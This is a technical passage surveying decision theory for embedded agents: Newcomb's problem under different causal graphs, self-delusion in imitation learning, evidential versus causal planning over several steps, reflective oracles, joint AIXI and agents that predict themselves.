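In all three graphs, 49.5% of the agents take one box and find it full, 49.5% take both and find the opaque box empty, and the predictor is wrong about the remaining 1%, so more data of the same kind can't favour one graph over another. The graphs make different predictions only when an experimenter assigns acts or policies at random. Each cell of the table gives the average payoff for one-boxing, then for two-boxing.

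| Graph | Observed agents | Acts assigned at random | Policies assigned at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads a trait | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 |
| Predictor copies the policy | $990,000 / $11,000 | $500,000 / $501,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| Predictor watches the act | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |

Randomizing the agent's acts can show whether the predictor observes the act, but not whether it copies the policy or reads a trait. To distinguish the last two, the experimenter has to assign policies before the predictor examines them. MacDermott and colleagues diagram Newcomb's problem first with a "predisposition" that causes both the act and the prediction, and then with the policy in that role. The two diagrams give the same result for do(Π) if the predisposition is the policy, but different results if it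 is an earlier cause of the policy.

It is easy to detect when the policy strongly influences the forecast. Suppose ten agents receive policies at random. If the predictor copies those policies, all ten forecasts will be right with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. If the predictor reads only the trait, the probability is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%.

It is much harder to show that the policy has too little influence to matter. Suppose the predictor copies the policy in a fraction λ of cases and reads the trait in the rest. Its accuracy in the ordinary population is 99% whatever λ is. Setting the policy to one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by 0.98λ. As in Sjölander's model, one-boxing is better if this increase exceeds 0.001, so λ need only be slightly above 0.001. An experimenter would need roughly two million agents in each group to distinguish an effect that small from no effect.

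*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a causal agent's choice can depend on which of two models it uses, even when both give every sequence of acts and observations the same probability. The agent's model has a *hidden state*, which stands for facts that the agent can't see and that may influence both its acts and its observations. Any such model can be rebuilt with only one possible hidden state, without changing those probabilities, by turning the uncertainty about the hidden state into chance in how the environment responds. In Newcomb's problem, this replaces a box that was filled beforehand with one that is filled after the act. An evidential agent chooses the same way in both models. A causal agent takes both boxes in the original model and one box in the rebuilt one. Everitt and colleagues leave open how a modeller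 should decide which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

### Learning the extra arrows

In one proposal, the agent learns from experience which causal graph to use. It starts like an act-level causal agent, by cutting all arrows into its act. It then considers graphs with new arrows from the act to any other variable, including ones that come before it, and works out which graph predicts best. It chooses the act with the best effects according to that graph. The new arrows don't have to stand for physical causes.

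The proposal was a response to a game in which the agent says "zero" or "one". It earns 3 if its number differs from a near-perfect predictor's forecast and loses 1 if they match, and it can stop playing whenever it likes. An act-level causal agent holds the forecast fixed. Whatever it believes about the forecast, at least one of the numbers has a 50% or better chance of differing from it, so the agent expects at least

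0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1

per round. It loses 1 in nearly every round and never stops. An agent that can add an arrow from its act to the forecast soon finds that this arrow improves its predictions, expects to lose 1, and leaves. In the same way, it learns to take one box in a repeated Newcomb's problem and to cooperate with a twin whose choices always match its own.

But the three graphs above predict the record equally well, so better predictions can't be the whole reason for adding an arrow. The proposal works in these games because the agent has a record of its *own* acts under changing policies. When it switches from two boxes to one, the contents of the opaque box change too. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent that switched between smoking and not smoking would keep the same lesion and find that its risk of cancer stayed the same. Repeated trials by one agent can therefore distinguish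 a predictor from a fixed trait, but not from a common cause that changes along with the agent's choices, as a passing mood might. An agent that faces a problem only once has only other agents' records, which leave the graph undetermined.

The result also depends on how the agent varies its acts. If it chooses by tossing a coin whose outcome the predictor can't foresee, its acts no longer match the forecasts, so it removes the arrow between them from its world model and takes both boxes.

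XOR blackmail can also lead the agent to add a spurious arrow from paying to termites. Among homeowners who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do, so the arrow improves every prediction about them. The agent can discover that the arrow is spurious only by including the years without a letter, when it had no payment to make. Over all years, termites are equally common whether its policy is to pay or to refuse. The agent would therefore do better to attach the new arrows to its policy and to learn from policies it has varied.

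### The agent's own acts as evidence

A joint model causes a different problem if it is learned from watching someone who knew more than the agent does. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box holds the prize always opens that one. A model trained on the expert's choices learns, correctly, that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

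Now an agent that doesn't know where the prize is uses the model to imitate the expert. The model gives each box a probability of one half, so the agent picks one at random. It then adds its own act to the history and asks the model what comes next. If Θ is the box with the prize and A the box opened, the model returns

Pr(Θ = a | A = a) = 1

The agent is now certain that it has found the prize, whichever box it opened. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. Their remedy is to treat the agent's own acts as interventions and to condition only on what comes from outside. The act is then no evidence about where the prize was:

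Pr(Θ = a | do(A = a)) = Pr(Θ = a) = 1/2

Another test used five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. In three runs of 20 rounds, an agent that conditioned on its own acts settled once on the best machine and twice on a wrong one. In three runs where it treated its acts as interventions, the agent explored more and came to favour the best machine.

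The agent got stuck because losing on a machine made it more confident that the machine was the best. Suppose it plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss alone should cut the odds of machine 3 being the best, relative to any other machine, to a third (0.25/0.75). But the agent also treats its own choice as a sign of expert knowledge, which multiplies those odds by six (0.6/0.1). Together, the two updates double the odds.

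Ortega and colleagues think that language models are open to the same mistake, because a model's own reply looks just like text written by somebody who knew the facts. If a company trains its next model on such replies, that model will learn to repeat their errors. They expect the effect to be small when the observations already reveal what the expert knew.

Their remedy depends on the causal graph. If opening a box determined where the prize was, the arrow would run from A to Θ, and intervening on A would correctly make the agent certain of the prize. So the agent can't apply the remedy using only a record of acts and observations, and adding more recordings of the expert doesn't supply the graph. If the agent chooses a different act from the recorded one during training, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. Another recording that begins with the agent's act may come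 from a case with the prize in a different place. Ortega and colleagues recommend a training method that needs an expert to watch the agent and show, at each step, what an informed person would have done.

Treating acts as interventions also leads act-level causal decision theory to take both boxes. Suppose Newcomb's predictor has run a copy of the agent, and the agent initially thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both.

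| | Chance that the opened box holds the prize | Chance that the box is full if the agent one-boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on the act | 1 | 0.99 |
| Intervene on the act | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Intervene on the agent's policy | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Intervening on the act corrects the delusion about the prize, but it also removes the link between the agent and its simulation. The agent can keep that link and still correct the delusion by intervening on its policy instead, because the policy influenced the predictor's copy but not the prize. However, a model trained on other people's behaviour has no variable for this agent's policy, so the agent would have to add one.

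An evidential decision theorist can also avoid the delusion. The model goes wrong about the prize because it treats an uninformed guess as an expert's choice. An agent that gives probability *h* to the hypothesis that it is guessing calculates

Pr(prize | act) = (1 − h) × 1 + h × 0.5 = 1 − h/2

which is one half if it is certain that it is guessing. If it is unsure, the first frog settles the matter, because the expert never finds one. In Newcomb's problem with a simulation, by contrast, the match between act and forecast really does hold for this agent. Conditioning on the act leads to false beliefs only when the model is wrong about where the act came from.

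### Acts that the model rules out

An accurate joint model creates another difficulty for evidential agents. An evidential agent values an act by conditioning on it, which it can't do if the act has probability zero. If it has learned with certainty that it always takes one box, the value of taking both is undefined in its model.

Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every act a nonzero probability in every hidden state, so the predictor in their version of Newcomb's problem can't be perfect. They acknowledge that this is awkward, because the agent follows a deterministic policy while its model still gives some probability to acts the agent won't take.

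A small probability makes the value defined, but the value then depends on *why* the model leaves room for the act. Consider an agent that is almost certain it will take one box. If its remaining doubt concerns its policy, taking both boxes would reveal a two-boxing policy, and two-boxing is worth $11,000. The doubt might instead concern a slip of the hand that the predictor's copy doesn't share. Taking both boxes would then reveal nothing about the policy, and two-boxing is worth

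0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

which is $1,000 more than one-boxing. If slips account for a share *g* of the remaining doubt, two-boxing is worth $11,000 + $980,000g. This exceeds $990,000 when *g* is above 979/980, or about 99.9%. The threshold is the same as for an agent that is unsure whether it is intervening, because a slip of this kind is an intervention in the technical sense.

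An evidential agent would take both boxes because it was sure enough that its policy was to take only one. Its model of itself would then be wrong, and a predictor that had simulated this reasoning would have left the opaque box empty.

*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) explains why a learned model may contain nothing useful about untried acts. It distinguishes three kinds of model by what each predicts. An environment model predicts observations from any sequence of acts, and an agent model predicts acts from any sequence of observations. A joint model predicts only what this agent and this environment will do together. In all three, two histories count as the same state if the model makes the same predictions after both.

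In one example, an environment hides a coin. One act tosses it again and the other leaves it alone, and after either act the agent gets a reading of the coin that is 80% accurate. An agent that keeps leaving the coin alone can become 80% sure of heads, then 94%, then 98.5%, and so on, so the full environment model has infinitely many states. But a simple controller that leaves the coin alone only once or twice between tosses never gets more than three readings of the same toss. Only seven degrees of confidence can then arise, and a finite joint model predicts everything that happens. That model can't predict what would happen after a tenth reading of the same toss, since the controller never gets one.

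A model learned from an agent's own behaviour may therefore describe an environment under one particular policy, even if it appears to describe the environment alone. If an agent always takes both boxes, a joint model only has to record that the opaque box is empty 99% of the time. That model contains no information about one-boxing, and it fits all three graphs for Newcomb's problem.

A separate environment model wouldn't be enough either if the predictor knows only the probability *r* that the agent will take one box. An environment model learned at *r* = 0.9 becomes false when the agent changes its policy to *r* = 0.1. Baltieri and colleagues assume that observations depend on acts and past events, and not separately on the policy, so their environment models don't cover this kind of predictor.

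### Planning over several steps

With several decisions to make, an evidential agent has to choose how much of its future behaviour to treat as news. Everitt and colleagues define two versions of evidential decision theory for this setting and one of causal decision theory. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the next act, *e* the next observation and *s* the hidden state. The theories differ in the probability that they use for the next observation:

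Action-evidential: Pr(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: Pr(e | h, a, all later acts follow the policy)

Causal: Pr(e | h, do(a)) = Σ Pr(s | h) × Pr(e | s, h, a), taken over every s

The action-evidential agent uses the same formula as the causal agent, except that it weights each hidden state *s* by Pr(s | h, a), so its next act counts as evidence about *s*.

The paper's main example replaces the smoking lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. If the agent skips the doctor, it may later meet a kitten that it would enjoy petting. The action-evidential and policy-evidential agents would both refuse to pet the kitten, because petting it would be evidence of infection. The policy-evidential agent also skips the doctor, because it takes its plan not to pet any kitten as evidence that it is healthy. The action-evidential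 agent doesn't count the plan as evidence when it decides about the doctor, so it goes. The causal agent also goes, and would pet a kitten if it met one.

In another example, the agent may look into Newcomb's opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents decline to look, even though looking is free, because they know that they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents. The causal agent is indifferent to looking. But it will pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 for two-boxing, provided it can sign before the predictor makes the forecast. Against a 99% accurate predictor, it ends up with $690,000 on average with the contract and $11,000 without it.

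Everitt and colleagues prove that their causal theory has only one version, because setting all of the agent's future acts gives the next observation the same probability as setting only the next act. Their policy is only a list of future acts, and an intervention on a later act can't affect an earlier observation. This result is consistent with the difference of nearly a million dollars between do(D) and do(Π) in Newcomb's problem, since their graph has no variable for a policy that exists beforehand and that a predictor can copy.

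All three of their agents also treat *past* acts as evidence about the hidden state, which distinguishes their causal agent from the one that Ortega and colleagues recommend. Suppose both causal agents start with a model of the slot-machine expert. Before a round, Everitt and colleagues' agent doesn't treat its next choice as evidence about which machine is best. After the round it does, so it can still come to believe that a bad machine is best because it chose that machine. In the parasite example, though, past acts are useful evidence. If the agent really did pet several kittens on impulse, it should suspect an infection, but an agent that treated all those acts as interventions would not.

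The theories assume that the agent is given an accurate model and has a finite lifetime and finitely many acts. They don't explain how the agent could identify itself in the model.

### Model classes with room for the agent

An agent that learns by Bayesian updating can discover its true situation only if its prior gives that situation a positive probability. Such a prior has a *grain of truth*. This is hard to arrange when the world contains other agents like itself, because a planner usually needs more computing power than the environments it plans for. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose each player considers only policies of the form "cooperate until round *t* or until the other defects, then defect forever". The best response to any beliefs about these policies also has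 this form. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response can fall outside the enlarged set.

The solution uses a *reflective oracle*, which answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle too. Given a program T, an input *x* and a probability *p*, the oracle answers 1 if T outputs 1 on *x* with probability above *p*. It answers 0 if that probability is below *p* and T outputs 0 the rest of the time. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

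The permission to randomise prevents a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle which output it is more likely to give and then gives the other one. No fixed answer could be right. The oracle answers 0 or 1 with equal probability, the program outputs each half the time, and both answers are then allowed. (The traveller in Death in Damascus reaches the same balance when she is equally inclined towards both cities.)

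Leike and colleagues consider all environments that a program with access to the oracle can compute. They prove that the best policy for a Bayesian agent with a suitable prior over this class is itself computable with the oracle. The agent's prior therefore has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other agents as powerful as itself. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle, but one can approximate it with answers that eventually settle on the right values.

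But the agent treats its own acts as inputs to its model rather than predicting them, so choosing one gives it no evidence about what similar agents will choose. If the agents know the game and play it repeatedly, they approach a Nash equilibrium. In a one-shot Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect.

If the agents don't know the game, even a grain of truth may not be enough for them to learn to respond well to one another. An agent that starts out nearly certain that any departure from its current policy leads to zero reward forever will never experiment, so it won't find out that it was wrong. Leike and colleagues show that agents can avoid this by Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting for a while as if it were true. Such agents learn to respond well to one another, but only in situations they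 reach. An agent that never sees a full box in Transparent Newcomb doesn't learn what would follow from leaving the thousand there.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct way to put an agent's policy into its world model is to predict acts and observations by the same method. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study what happens when this is done with AIXI, an ideal of general intelligence that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the acts with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. AIXI treats itself as outside its environment, as a person playing a video game is outside the game.

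Their variant, *joint AIXI*, spreads its beliefs over programs that generate the entire history, acts included. If hypothesis *i* starts with weight wᵢ, its weight once the agent considers act *a* after history *h* is

wᵢ × νᵢ(h, a) / ξ(h, a)

where νᵢ is the probability that the hypothesis gives to this history and act, and ξ is the weighted average over all hypotheses. A hypothesis that predicted the act gains weight, so the act counts as evidence about which world the agent is in. Wyeth and Hutter identify this as the action-evidential theory of Everitt and colleagues.

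Many researchers had assumed that an agent whose world model contains its own policy would fail to learn, and Wyeth and Hutter prove that it can fail. They consider an environment that repeats the agent's last act as a reward of 0 or 1. For some infinite sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictions never settle on this rule, and the total probability it gives to the rewards it has received shrinks towards zero. Ordinary AIXI learns the rule whatever the acts are, because it doesn't model its own acts.

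They also prove that if the weighted average ξ is rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol sum to one, joint AIXI learns to predict any deterministic computable environment that keeps responding, whatever the acts are. Without this rescaling, ξ normally reserves some probability for histories that stop. Whether the result extends to environments that involve chance is an open question.

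Neither theorem settles how joint AIXI would behave. The negative result relies on a sequence of acts that an adversary picks and that no computable rule could produce. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI, choosing its own acts, would ever produce such a sequence. The theorems also cover only prediction, and an agent can perfectly predict what follows the acts it takes and still pass over better ones.

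An agent can predict its own acts without reasoning evidentially. An earlier agent called Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its policy and its environment, but its prior treats the two as independent, so learning what it will do tells it nothing about the rest of the world. Wyeth and Hutter show that its predictions of observations are essentially those of ordinary AIXI. An act is evidence about a predictor or a twin only if the prior connects the policy with the environment.

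### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* that a prior favouring simple worlds connects an agent's policy to its environment. Their agents have beliefs about *universes*, each of which contains both the agent and its environment. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run unrelated programs, so it gets more weight in the prior. The agent's policy is therefore always informative about its environment. The agents may be similar because they share an origin, as two copies of one AI model do, or because they arrived at the same solution separately.

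This makes the agents evidential reasoners, and they cooperate in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. They don't need to be certain that they face a twin. Suppose an agent gives probability *w* to universes in which the opponent always acts as it does, and the rest to universes in which the opponent cooperates with some fixed probability. Suppose also that its own act doesn't change *w*. With the payoffs used earlier, cooperating is worth

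w × $1,000,000 − $1,000

more than defecting. The agent therefore cooperates if *w* exceeds one in a thousand. It needn't see the opponent's source code or have the logical arrow that functional decision theory requires, because it can learn from experience how often others act as it does.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that evidential reasoning is rational for an agent that is part of its world. Causal theorists usually object that the agent can't change its twin's act, and that objection still applies when the agent predicts the act more accurately.

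The results of Meulemans and colleagues depend on a grain of truth, which is a more demanding requirement here than for Leike and colleagues. The true universe includes the agent's own planning, so the prior has to allow for an agent that plans with that same prior. Meulemans and colleagues construct a predictor that meets this requirement, as an alternative to reflective oracles. Like AIXI, it is a theoretical ideal, not a practical program. If the requirement fails, the agent can end up modeling somebody else's choices instead of its own, like the imitator of the prize expert.

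If it holds, the agents' predictions become accurate, and their policies approach what Meulemans and colleagues call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, where each agent acts nearly optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others. These beliefs match the real similarities between the agents only under further conditions. The convergence theorem covers the histories that actually occur, and experience can't correct a belief about an act that the agent never performs. Two similar agents that have always defected may therefore keep defecting, because each believes that the other would defect even if it cooperated itself.
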